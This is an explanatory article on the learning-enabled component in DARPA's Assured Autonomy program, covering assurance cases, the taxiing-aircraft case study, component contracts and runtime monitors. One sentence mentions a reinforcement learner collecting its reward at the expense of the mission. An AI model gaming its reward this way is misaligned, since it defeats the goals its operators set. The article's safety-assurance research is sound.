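# The learning-enabled component in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

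## What DARPA meant by a learning-enabled component

A learning-enabled component (LEC) is a part of a larger physical system whose behavior comes from machine learning rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A typical example is a neural network that finds the lane in a camera image, inside a car whose steering and brakes run on ordinary software. The term belongs to the study of cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines, such as aircraft and cars, in which software senses and controls physical processes. In 2017, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the U.S. Department of Defense (DoD), created a program focused on LECs, called Assured Autonomy, to find ways to show that a vehicle with learned parts is safe to use.

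### The program and its problem

Sandeep Neema became a program manager at DARPA in July 2016 and, according to a DARPA speaker biography, conceived Assured Autonomy there. In July 2017 DARPA (2017) invited potential bidders to a briefing on August 15, where Neema presented the plan in *Assured Autonomy* (2017). A public announcement followed on August 16 and the solicitation, HR001117S0045, on August 18. HigherGov's *Assured Autonomy* (2017), a page on a site that tracks government contracts, lists an October 19 deadline for proposals. In its February 2018 budget documents, the DoD called the program an outgrowth of Explainable Artificial Intelligence, a DARPA effort to build learning systems that can give reasons for their conclusions. The documents list funding for Assured Autonomy of $14.7 million for fiscal 2018 and $18.02 million for fiscal 2019.

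The armed services already had many uncrewed vehicles, but Neema described their use in safety-critical work as "challenging and controversial". Safety standards had been developed for machines with a human operator. He added that existing assurance methods assume a system that does not learn once it is in service (DARPA, 2017).

Instead of following the standards, a developer could run the autonomous vehicle long enough to compare its accident rate with that of the human-operated vehicle it replaces. Serious accidents are rare, so the comparison needs an enormous number of trials. Neema, citing a 2016 RAND Corporation report, gave figures of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA held that it gives very little confidence about improbable events with grave consequences. Neema favored a goal-oriented approach, in which developers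 would state the safety and functional goals explicitly and then gather evidence that the system meets them, whatever process they had used to build it.

The solicitation divided this work into four technical areas, summarized in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017). Design for Assurance called for tools to model, verify and test systems with learned parts. Assurance Monitoring and Control covered learning algorithms that stay within safety constraints, along with software that checks the system in operation. Dynamic Assurance required teams to express the safety argument formally enough for a computer to re-evaluate it while the vehicle was running. Integration and Experimentation Platform covered the test vehicles, simulators and challenge problems.

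Contractors who won work on the vehicles could not also win work in the other three areas, which separated the people who set the problems from the people who built the tools. Neema expected to use two vehicle platforms to show that the tools did not depend on one kind of machine. His schedule ran for four years from May 2018, with one phase of 18 months and two of 15 months.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

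Engineers were using the term before the program began. In *The Fourth Component of Societal-Scale CPS*, Vanderbilt University slides dated March 7, 2017, Sztipanovits (2017) asked how to guarantee system-level safety when some components can learn. The slides use the phrase "Learning Enabled Components" and already pair evidence from design time with evidence from operation. Neema took his doctorate at Vanderbilt and later became a professor there, so a shared origin is plausible, but neither man's slides credit anyone with the term. DARPA was not strict about the wording. Its news release about the program, *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), expands LEC as "learning enabled capabilities".

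DARPA's program page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines an LEC as a component that works in a changing, unstructured environment and whose behavior depends on "background knowledge". The component has "acquired and updated" this knowledge by means of a "learning process".

DARPA leaves "background knowledge" undefined, but the kinds of learning it had in mind suggest what the phrase covers. In an image classifier, the knowledge is the numerical weights from training. In a controller built by reinforcement learning, where software improves by trial and reward, it is a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In a component that learns a vehicle's dynamics, it is a model of how the vehicle responds to commands. An engineer can read all the code of such a component and still not know how it will behave, because its behavior depends on numbers that came from data.

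The phrase "learning process" does not specify an algorithm. The word "updated" leaves some doubt about whether an LEC must keep learning after deployment, and later users of the term disagreed about this. *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by researchers at Vanderbilt, requires only that engineers build the component with the help of data-driven techniques.

It may seem odd that a definition of a component should mention the environment. A second set of slides helps to explain it. Sztipanovits (2017), in *Societal-Scale CPS*, wrote the aim of model-based design as

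S ∥ E ⊨ R

where S is a model of the system, E a model of its environment and R the requirements. The formula means that the system, running together with its environment, satisfies the requirements. Designers look for an S that makes it true, and for that they need an E. Sztipanovits distinguished uncertainty that is rooted in physics, which no one can remove, from uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. He considered lack of knowledge the dominant problem in large cyber-physical systems, and he proposed learning and adaptation as the way to deal with it. On this view engineers reach for machine learning when they cannot write down E. Unfortunately a proof that the system is safe needs E as well, so the situation that makes an LEC attractive also makes it hard to verify.

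Any system with one or more LECs counts, in DARPA's vocabulary, as a learning-enabled cyber-physical system (LE-CPS). A single learned part is enough.

DARPA kept the definition general on purpose, to encourage abstractions and tools that would work across many kinds of learning and many applications. The program page lists three kinds that it admits:

- supervised learning, for training classifiers
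- reinforcement learning, for developing control policies
- algorithms that learn the dynamics of a system

Neema's slides also list model types, including neural networks, graphical models and decision trees. They show how all three kinds of learning might be combined in a hypothetical autonomous ship that trails another vessel. A classifier would recognize objects at sea and infer how they should behave under COLREGS, the international rules for avoiding collisions. Reinforcement or imitation learning would work out the fleeing vessel's tactics and choose the pursuer's course, and a third set of algorithms would learn how both ships move.

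A definition this broad covers components that are hard to assure for different reasons. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, work that the program funded, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) define LECs about as broadly as DARPA does, as software components that use knowledge acquisition and machine learning. They observe that the difficulties of assurance are largely specific to the algorithm, the implementation and the use. For example, a reinforcement learner may find a way to collect its reward at the expense of the mission, which is not a risk for a network trained to measure a distance. LECs also vary in size. A vehicle's software usually passes data through a pipeline of perception, localization, planning and control. Engineers may replace one or several of these functions with an LEC, or train a single network that turns sensor readings directly into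 control commands. In that last design, the LEC is most of the software, so the word "component" does little to distinguish it from the rest of the system.

### Why treat machine learning as a component

Neema's argument for the component framing started from the assurance case, a structured argument that engineers already use to link claims about a system's safety to the evidence for them. The top claim might be that a car will stop before it hits an obstacle. Narrower claims about sensors, software and brakes support it, and test reports, proofs and other engineering data support those narrower claims.

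Engineers first model a conventional system as a set of connected components. They then verify the models mathematically, run them in simulation and test the finished system. The results are evidence for the claims in the assurance case. Neema held that if the system does not learn and its environment is well characterized, only the accuracy of the models and the coverage of the tests limit the assurance case.

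Neema illustrated this with a car's brakes. In a manual brake-by-wire system, the driver presses a pedal and electronics carry the command to the brakes. Engineers can specify what should happen at each pedal position, then model and test it. Neema marked this as a system whose safety can be assured. The automated version brakes by itself to avoid collisions. It adds a vision sensor, a perception algorithm such as a trained neural network, and an adaptive controller that learns the system's dynamics. Neema marked it as a system whose safety no one could assure. Much of the braking hardware can be the same in both cars, and the difficulty comes from the learned parts. By treating those parts as components, DARPA could keep the methods that already worked for the rest of the machine.

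An LEC such as a perception network is easy to place in a system diagram because it has inputs and outputs like any other part, but it is hard to produce evidence about how it will behave. A proof about a model is only as reliable as the model, and nobody has an accurate model of everything a camera may see on a road. Testers cannot say what fraction of all possible street scenes they have covered. In Neema's account, learning from data introduces uncertainty into the design and unpredictable behavior into operation. The claims in the assurance case then lose their support, even though the structure of the argument has not changed.

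A component that keeps learning adds another problem. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), another paper from the program, points out that changes to the system or its learned parts can invalidate an assurance case that reviewers have already accepted. It concludes that existing techniques may not be enough, and that the system and its assurance case need to evolve together.

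Neema's proposal kept the structure, in which components yield evidence and the evidence supports an argument, but changed what the learned parts contribute. Conventional parts yield evidence, which his slides write as E. Learned parts yield "conditional evidence", written E′. The slides do not define the condition, but the instructions to bidders make the idea fairly clear. Design teams would show by proof or testing that an LEC behaves well under certain assumptions. They would give those assumptions to the monitoring teams, who would write software to check them during operation. For example, a result that holds only for daylight images can support a safety claim in daylight, as long as an onboard monitor can detect when daylight has ended.

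Under this plan, conditional evidence could come from design work, in the form of formal proofs, measurements of test coverage and properties that follow from the system's architecture. It could also come from safe forms of reinforcement learning and from software that enforces safety constraints or detects a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a component meets in operation and its training data. The program also planned for guards, which pair a runtime monitor with a safe action or backup.

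Because some evidence may lapse, the assurance case has to be able to change. The Dynamic Assurance teams were to build cases that combine ordinary and conditional evidence, deploy them on the vehicle and re-evaluate them there as reports arrived from the monitors. DARPA called this continual assurance. Developers provisionally assure safety and correct function at design time, and the system's monitors and assurance case then update that assurance as the machine and its surroundings change. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, repeated the definition five years later in *Assured Autonomy* (2022).

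The component framing also suited existing engineering practice. Asaadi and colleagues note that regulators already require components on civil aircraft to meet minimum performance standards of their own. Sztipanovits gave a more theoretical reason in his March slides, which called for frameworks in which engineers compute a system's properties from those of its components. If that were possible for learned parts, a team could assess a network once and use the result in many vehicles. He listed what is reusable across systems among the unsolved problems, so this was still a hope when the program began.

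### The illustrative targets

The briefing put numbers on the ambition, and the unit for part of it was the LEC.

| Measure | Before the program | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system in design-time assurance | 10+ dimensions, no LECs | 20 dimensions, 1–2 LECs | 40 dimensions, 2–4 LECs | 100 dimensions, 4–6 LECs |
| Monitoring overhead | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
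| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | one tenth | one hundredth | one thousandth |

Neema labeled these targets "illustration purposes" and told bidders to propose metrics suited to their own methods. The dimensions are the quantities, such as position and speed, that together with any discrete modes describe the system's state at a given moment. Overhead is the extra load that monitoring places on the system's resources, relative to normal use. The target in the last row was to reduce the number of physical trials to between 10 and 100.

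The slide also rates the LECs as low, mid and high across the three phases, apparently for complexity, but gives no way to measure it. The number of LECs is a poor measure by itself, since one LEC may be a small decision tree and another a network with millions of parameters. Still, the numbers give some idea of how far the field had to go. Neema's entry for existing methods on systems with LECs was "N/A", and even the last phase was to have no more than six LECs in one machine.

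### The taxiing task

One of the program's test problems, which several teams worked on, is a manageable example of the scheme. An aircraft has to taxi along a runway or taxiway without a pilot, keeping to the centerline. DARPA reported that Boeing provided a flight simulator setup and a small test aircraft as platforms, and that the challenge problems also included avoiding obstacles on the runway. Boeing's partners were the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT, where Asaadi, Denney and Pai worked. The program's website, Assured Autonomy, lists the Boeing system as Deep Taxi. Other teams worked with a military ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle.

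In the version that Asaadi and colleagues describe, a camera on the wing points toward the nose of the aircraft. Each image goes to a deep neural network with roughly 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The network outputs a single number, the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance between the nose wheel and the centerline. It is negative when the wheel is left of the line and positive when it is right. Conventional navigation and control software uses this number to compute the steering and thrust. The network is therefore the LEC, and it acts as a sensor. An image of 360 by 200 pixels in three color channels contains 216,000 values, so this one component's input is far larger than the 100 state dimensions that Neema set as a target for a whole system.

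Asaadi and colleagues collected their data from a commercial flight simulator, at an airport where parts of the centerline are hard to see. They could set the weather to clear, overcast, foggy, low visibility or scattered clouds, and the time to 7 a.m., noon, 2 p.m. or 6 p.m. While the aircraft taxied under software or manual control, they captured the images on the screen and labeled each one with the true cross-track error from the simulator's internal variables. They trained the network on images from clear conditions at noon and kept other conditions for testing.

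The claims in an assurance case for this aircraft are at different levels. The main safety claim is that the aircraft does not veer off the runway. A related claim is that it follows the centerline, which Asaadi and colleagues make more precise by requiring the true cross-track error y to stay within a set limit d throughout the run (|y| ≤ d). The claim about the LEC concerns the accuracy of its estimate ŷ, measured by the size of the sensor error ŷ − y. Evidence about this error from clear noon images is conditional in Neema's sense, because it may not carry over to fog or evening light.

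The two quantities are easy to confuse because both are distances called errors. The controller steers using ŷ and has no access to y. If the network outputs zero while the nose wheel is three meters to the right of the line, the controller makes no correction, and the aircraft stays three meters off or drifts further. A brief error of the same size may do no harm if the network's estimates from the next images are accurate. An accurate network therefore supports the claim that the aircraft keeps to the centerline, but the assurance case also needs an argument about how the controller and the aircraft respond to the network's mistakes over time.

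## The case for gathering evidence about the component itself

Counting a vehicle's rare failures takes an enormous number of trials, but engineers can measure a perception network's error on every labeled image. In a simulator, they can collect a few thousand of these measurements in fog or at dusk without putting an aircraft at risk. The measurements also help locate faults. A run might fail because of the network, the controller or the brakes, but a large error in the network's estimate points to the network.

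This is the main attraction of measuring the LEC itself and carrying the results up to the assurance case for the whole machine.

### A network as a block in the design

Vanderbilt University developed the Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC) toolchain, a set of design tools for this kind of work. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a slide deck by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, credits Assured Autonomy and the Air Force Research Laboratory with the funding.

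An engineer using the tools first draws the vehicle as a block diagram in SysML, a standard graphical language for system design. The blocks represent hardware and software, including trained networks, and the connections represent flows of signals, energy and material. The diagram can hold alternative implementations of the same block, so a team can try a different network without redrawing the vehicle. The tools then generate the skeleton of the code that connects the components.

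To build the network, a developer chooses a vehicle configuration, a mission and an environment, and runs the simulation repeatedly with different settings. The developer then trains the network on the recorded data and evaluates it. For each trained network, the tools save a file listing the address of every data file used in training. If the developer started from an earlier network, the new file also includes a copy of that network's file, so anyone can trace the new network back to its original data.

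This kind of record-keeping matters more for an LEC than for an ordinary part, because no engineer derived the LEC's behavior from an analytical model. If a network performs badly in low sun, an engineer can use the records to check whether the training data included any low sun, and to reproduce the network and test a correction. The toolchain also holds the assurance argument, in which an engineer can cite test results and formal verification as evidence for particular claims.

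A training set is finite and may leave out situations that the vehicle will meet, so Vanderbilt University does not present test results as sufficient, and the tools also build monitors for use in operation. Even good records do not establish how much confidence a set of test results justifies.

### Putting a number on confidence

Asaadi and colleagues, in work they presented at a conference in September 2019, tried to calculate that confidence for the taxiing network. Because the network acts as a sensor, they could draw on the terms that engineers already use for the reliability of position sensors:

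- accuracy, the closeness of the estimate to the true value
- precision, the variation between repeated estimates from the same input
- stability, the drift in the estimates over a sequence of images
- robustness, the variation in the estimates when the input is abnormal

The sensor should also work when the aircraft needs it, and a broken sensor should give either no output or an explicit error. Precision means little here because the network's parameters are fixed after training, so the same image always produces the same estimate. Of the remaining properties, the paper measures only accuracy.

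The simplest measure, the average error on a test set, does not help anyone decide whether to rely on the estimate from one particular image. Asaadi and colleagues wanted to predict the error for each image, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points. Here the points are images and the values are the network's errors.

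Comparing images pixel by pixel would be expensive, so they compared the features that the network itself computes in one of its later layers, after compressing them. In standard notation, the predicted error m for a new image and the variance v of that prediction are

m = kᵀK⁻¹e

v = c − kᵀK⁻¹k

where e lists the known errors, K holds the similarity between every pair of training images, k holds the similarity between the new image and each training image, and c is the variance before any data. The prediction is a weighted sum of known errors, with weights that depend on similarity. The variance is small when the predictor's training set contains close matches, and it rises toward c when there are none.

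m and v define a bell curve for the error on that image. For instance, if the predicted error were 0.2 meters with a standard deviation of 0.4 meters, the probability that the actual error is within one meter in either direction would be about 98%. An engineer with an accuracy requirement could put that probability directly into an assurance case. Asaadi and colleagues had no such requirement for the network, so they reported the distributions instead.

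The researchers ran the network on 5,600 samples from clear noon conditions, which matched its training, and overcast noon conditions. They used clustering to choose 600 of these samples to train the predictor, then tested it on other samples from the same two conditions. Of the actual errors, 68% fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two, compared with about 68% and 95% for a normal distribution.

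Asaadi and colleagues considered the predictor reasonably accurate on this evidence. The match at one standard deviation is very good. At two standard deviations, however, 9% of the errors fell outside the range instead of 5%, nearly twice as many as there should have been. This shortfall is more serious than a difference of four percentage points may seem, because a safety claim depends mainly on large errors.

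In one run in clear noon conditions, the predictor's uncertainty was abnormally high for roughly the first 350 samples, and some of the actual errors lay outside even the two-standard-deviation range. The predictions were accurate from there to about sample 1,200. Asaadi and colleagues hypothesize that the 600 training samples included too few from the part of the environment where uncertainty was high. They found a similar rise in uncertainty on images from foggy noon and clear evening conditions, which were new to both the network and the predictor. They propose using such increases as a sign of distribution shift.

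The run is partly encouraging, because the uncertainty rose where the predictions were poor. It also shows that "clear, noon" is too coarse a description of what the evidence covers. Another weakness is that the method uses the network's own features. If the network computes similar features for two very different images, the predictor will also treat the images as similar, and may miss the kind of mistake it is meant to detect.

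### An accurate part in an unsafe system

Even a perfect measurement of the network's accuracy would not show that the aircraft is safe, because the Gaussian process evaluates one image at a time and the aircraft responds to a sequence of them. For example, two networks whose errors are always 20 centimeters in size would have the same average error size but could steer the aircraft differently. Errors that alternate between left and right would largely cancel, while errors that are always to the same side would make the controller hold the aircraft 20 centimeters off the line.

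Asaadi and colleagues accept the objection. They write that assurance of the whole system is ultimately what matters, and they list relating the predictor's uncertainty to the aircraft's position as future work.

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* uses a new measure, Pr(|y| < 2 m), the probability that the aircraft's true cross-track error y is less than two meters. Industrial partners obtained the two-meter limit from professional pilots. The paper states that an aircraft with a highly accurate network can still exceed that limit.

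The researchers calculated the probability with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another over time. In the model, the aircraft's position depends on its previous position and on the neural network's previous estimates, because the controller used them to steer. The model also uses the current image and the output of a detector for images unlike the training data. It forecasts the position over six steps of 0.33 seconds, a period based on how long the aircraft takes to leave the runway after crossing the two-meter limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim fails, and the system can command the aircraft to slow down or stop.

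In one test, the researchers ran a perception network trained only in clear weather under an overcast sky at 12:15 p.m. When the aircraft was outside the limit, the network's own estimate showed this in 1% of cases, while the system model showed it in 99%. But when the aircraft was within the limit, the system model wrongly reported a violation in 20% of cases, while the network's estimate did so in none.

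This answers the objection well because the claim is now about the aircraft. But the system model includes 280 decision trees that the researchers trained on runway images, so the evidence about one learned part depends on another that needs its own evidence. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* acknowledges that the method should also apply to the system model, and that the validation so far is not exhaustive.

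### Deriving the component's contract from the safety requirement

A system-level measure indicates whether an existing network is good enough for a particular aircraft, but it gives the people training the next network no clear target. A contract can give them one, because it specifies what the network must guarantee and under what assumptions. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposed contracts based on an analysis of the network, but left open how these would relate to the safety of the whole system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) started instead with the safety requirement and derived what the network's outputs would have to be.

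They divided the taxiing system in two. M₁ is the conventional part, made up of the controller and the aircraft's motion. M₂ is the camera and the perception network. For a safety property P and a condition A on the network's outputs, the reasoning is:

1. M₁ keeps P true whenever its surroundings satisfy A.
2. M₂ satisfies A.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together keep P true.

Condition A is the network's contract. An algorithm finds it by letting the network's outputs take any values, tracing which sequences lead to an unsafe state, and ruling those out. The result is the weakest possible contract, meaning that, within the model, a network is safe in this aircraft if and only if it satisfies the contract.

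The case study uses TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates cross-track error and heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the centerline and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. The simplest version of the model divides position into three bands (left, center and right) and heading into three, which makes nine possible estimates.

Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing further right. The contract accepts the correct estimate (right and pointing right) and two wrong ones (right and pointing straight, or center and pointing right). The controller responds to all three by turning left, which is what the aircraft needs. The remaining six estimates can take it off the taxiway or turn it too far. When the aircraft is centered and straight, the contract accepts any estimate, because the aircraft can recover from a single wrong turn if later estimates are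 good enough.

A contract like this answers much of the objection about accuracy, since it counts an error only if the error could lead to an unsafe state. It is also compact. With 101 position bands, a monitor-ready version of the contract has 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the model of the controller and aircraft. The calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner was using the derived specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

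Step 2 is the weak point. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove formally that the network satisfies the contract, because the network is too complex and no one can precisely model the camera and every condition it may meet. They recommend using the contract to test and train the network and to monitor its outputs. Other researchers try to learn the missing camera model from data. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) evaluates such a model on the taxiing task by comparing it with held-out images. A proof built on a learned camera model is only as reliable as that model, so step 2 depends on data in both approaches.

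### One network in bright and dark conditions

If the evidence for step 2 is statistical, the network will sometimes break its contract, and it helps to know how much danger this adds. *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, 2024) describes two ways to represent a network that is too hard to analyze: assume the worst about its outputs, or assign them probabilities. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities, on the grounds that contracts cannot quantify safety when the network fails to meet them.

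They split Boeing's images for TaxiNet into a bright set and a dark set. For each set they counted how often each true state of the aircraft led to each estimate. Their model has five position bands and three heading bands, which makes 15 states, plus one for failure.

| | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the heading estimate | 91.25% | 53.87% |
| Centered, straight aircraft: correct estimates | 964 | 499 |
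| Centered, straight aircraft: estimates of "centered, pointing left" | 44 | 621 |
| Probability of failure within 40 steps | 0.030 | 0.551 |

The danger begins with the error shown in the middle two rows. When the aircraft is centered and straight in the dark, the network is more likely to estimate that it is pointing left than to estimate its state correctly. Dividing each count by the total for that true state gives the probability of each estimate. The paper prints counts for only 4 of the 15 possible estimates for this state, so the exact totals are unknown, but the pointing-left estimate has a probability of at most 4% in bright conditions and at most 54% in the dark.

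Each estimate leads to a steering command, and each command moves the aircraft to a new state. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step is therefore the sum of the probabilities of the estimates whose commands take the aircraft from s to s′. A controller that receives "pointing left" turns right, so the 621 errors in the dark mean a high probability of an unnecessary right turn.

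Repeating this for every state gives a table of one-step probabilities, and multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities after many steps. An aircraft that starts centered and straight has a 0.009 probability of failure over 40 bright steps. From the worst starting state the figure is 0.221. Watson and colleagues assume at least a 90% chance of the good start and allow the worst start for the rest, which gives the value in the table:

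0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.221 ≈ 0.030

The error rate for heading is about five times as high in dark conditions as in bright ones (46.13% versus 8.75%). The probability of failure is about eighteen times as high, because the aircraft has less chance to recover from one mistake before the next. Pooling all the images into one table gives a failure probability of 0.307, which is ten times too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones.

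Watson and colleagues advise caution about the high failure probabilities because the model simplifies the real system. It also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the lighting and the aircraft's current state. Successive images of a dark taxiway look much alike, so real errors may persist longer than the model predicts.

There is no sign that DARPA's program also funded the later work on contracts and scenarios. The 2023 preprint has no funding statement, and Watson and colleagues credit the National Science Foundation and a gift from Amazon Web Services.

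The lighting results also show why one contract may not suit both conditions. A requirement of 90% heading accuracy would be met in bright light and broken in the dark. Lowering it to 50% would cover both, but would support only a very weak claim about safety. Watson and colleagues give a rule that makes the cost clear. If the probability of failure in each 20-step stretch is at most ε, and the aircraft ends each stretch in a condition that satisfies the same starting requirement, then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most

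1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright stretches alone, ε = 0.01, which limits the probability of failure over five stretches to about 5%. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, ε = 0.306, and the limit rises to about 84%. The true probabilities may be lower. Still, a contract that assumes bright light supports a much stronger claim than one that covers every condition, though the claim holds only while the light stays bright.

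## The case for guarding a component that cannot be fully assured

If a contract assumes bright light, the vehicle needs a guard for when the light fades. Having a guard may also reduce how much evidence about the network is necessary. If the guard will stop the aircraft before it leaves the taxiway, whatever the network estimates, then the safety claim can be based on the guard. The network only has to be good enough that the guard seldom intervenes.

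### Software that does nothing else

Darren Cofer, who led the Collins Aerospace team in Assured Autonomy, had earlier served on the committee that developed DO-178C, the guidance for software on civil aircraft. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) reduces DO-178C to the demands that software implement its requirements and do nothing else.

The second demand is hard to meet because nobody can write a test for a function they don't know exists. To address this, aviation engineers derive test cases from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code the tests exercise. They then have to explain any code the tests didn't reach. It may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that no one asked for.

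This method does not work for a neural network. The network's code performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a few tests can exercise all of it. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) adds that full coverage of a network does not reveal unintended behavior or gaps in the training data. Engineers also cannot trace the code back to requirements, because no layer or weight represents a design choice. Slides from NIST, the U.S. standards institute, make the same point about the coverage test required for life-critical aviation software.

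Cofer proposed allowing a network on an aircraft, accepting that it may contain surprises, and using a guard to stop them from affecting safety. The safety claim then depends on the guard's monitors, switch and safe alternative. If these are conventional software, the established assurance methods work on them.

He based this design on ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 standard for safely bounding the flight behavior of uncrewed aircraft that contain "complex functions". In his slides, he equates a complex function with an LEC and says the standard is meant to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the monitors are sufficient, so that developers can change the complex function after certification without recertifying the vehicle. If the FAA agreed, a developer could retrain a network on new images and leave most of the assurance case unchanged. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests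 based on the same principle, in which the safety software ran independently of an unassured autopilot.

### The taxiing demonstration

A monitor can check an LEC's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs or the state of the whole vehicle. For the taxiing aircraft, Collins Aerospace relied mainly on the state of the vehicle. Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network:

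- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the centerline by conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error.
- The inertial monitor works from measured acceleration, and serves when the other two are unavailable.

This order makes sense because the monitors accumulate error at different rates. If the GPS velocity is wrong by 0.02 meters per second to one side, the estimated position is wrong by 1.2 meters after a minute. The inertial monitor integrates twice, from acceleration to velocity and from velocity to position, so a constant error of 0.01 meters per second squared becomes 18 meters in the same minute (½ × 0.01 × 60²). It can bridge only short gaps, and it needs a good starting position from one of the other monitors. The vision monitor observes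 the line directly and does not accumulate error in this way, so the system also uses it to correct the GPS position.

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager turns its estimate into one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Under "normal", the network's estimates guide the aircraft at its usual speed. The manager orders the aircraft to slow or halt if it is too far from the centerline or would come to rest too far from it. The "slow" command exists because an aircraft stopped on a runway is also a hazard. At half the speed, the braking distance is about a quarter as long, and there is more time for the network's estimates to improve and the monitor's uncertainty to shrink. A fourth monitor, which judges whether the camera images resemble the training data, helps the aircraft recover from a temporary intervention.

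Cofer's team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software meets them. To simulate unexpected behavior, they deliberately trained a network poorly, using only morning images, and ran it at 16:00. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, and did so again with a network trained only on afternoon images and run at noon.

These runs show the whole chain working, from detection to command, but not how reliable it is. Cofer's slides present individual runs and no rates, so there is no measure of how often the monitors would miss a departure from the taxiway or stop the aircraft unnecessarily. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) claims only, in its abstract, that the demonstration shows how the technologies "could be used" to ensure safe operation. The team also chose the defect, and ordinary sensors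 could expose it.

If GPS and an edge detector can measure the cross-track error, the aircraft hardly seems to need a network. Cofer answers that the LEC provides accuracy, performance and efficiency, while the monitors only have to recognize when the aircraft is in danger. This division of labor is reasonable, but a guard is easiest to build where a conventional method can already do much of the LEC's job, and the LEC adds least there.

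### When halting is not an option

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the guard needs another safe action. The program's second-phase challenge problem was to avoid a collision with another aircraft. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary describe the LEC in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) as a small network that plans a route around the other aircraft and back to the original course. The network succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. They consider the failure rate too high for the network to work alone and call for an added safety layer. In 2021 they demonstrated the system live on a Cessna Caravan in Washington State.

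The Collins guard for this problem chooses between a plan from the network and one from a backup planner. It predicts the paths of both aircraft under each plan and assesses the separation. Cofer's 2023 slides include a test with an intentionally defective network. According to the slides, Collins and Boeing researchers also analyzed the collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a tool that checks mathematical properties of neural networks. They found that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

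This is a good argument for a guard, but to reduce failures from 2% of encounters to one in a million, the guard would have to resolve all but one in 20,000 of the cases that the network gets wrong. Osipychev and colleagues found that most failures began with the other aircraft already so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. A backup plan probably could not prevent those conflicts, so the guard would have to act earlier, before the network had visibly failed.

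### A monitor for unfamiliar inputs

Some vehicles have no second source for the quantity that the LEC estimates. An alternative is to check whether the LEC is receiving the kind of input it was trained on. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a monitor for distribution shift at Vanderbilt, partly with DARPA funding. It works in four steps:

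1. Before deployment, engineers set aside calibration images from the same conditions as the training images. A program gives each one a score for how strange it is relative to the training set.
2. In operation, the monitor scores each new image and computes a p-value, the fraction of calibration images that are at least as strange.
3. It combines several p-values into a single number.
4. It raises an alarm when that number, or a running total based on it, passes a threshold.

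If 51 of 2,040 calibration images, for example, are at least as strange as a new image, the new image has a p-value of 51/2,040, or 0.025. This is not alarming by itself, because in familiar conditions the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of images fall below 0.05. At 20 images a second, a monitor that reacted to every image below 0.05 would raise a false alarm about once a second.

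The third step therefore looks for many small p-values together. The combined number is

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε

where pₖ are the recent p-values and the integral averages over all values of ε between 0 and 1. A single value of ε is enough to see the effect. At ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Ten p-values of 0.01 give nearly ten million, while ten of 0.5 give about 0.03.

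Camera images are too large to compare with the whole training set in real time, so Cai and Koutsoukos trained two neural networks to score how unfamiliar each image is. The first, an autoencoder, compresses an image and reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error is the score. It produces several reconstructions of each image, and each one gives a p-value. The second, called SVDD, maps familiar images close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as the score. It takes its p-values from the last several frames.

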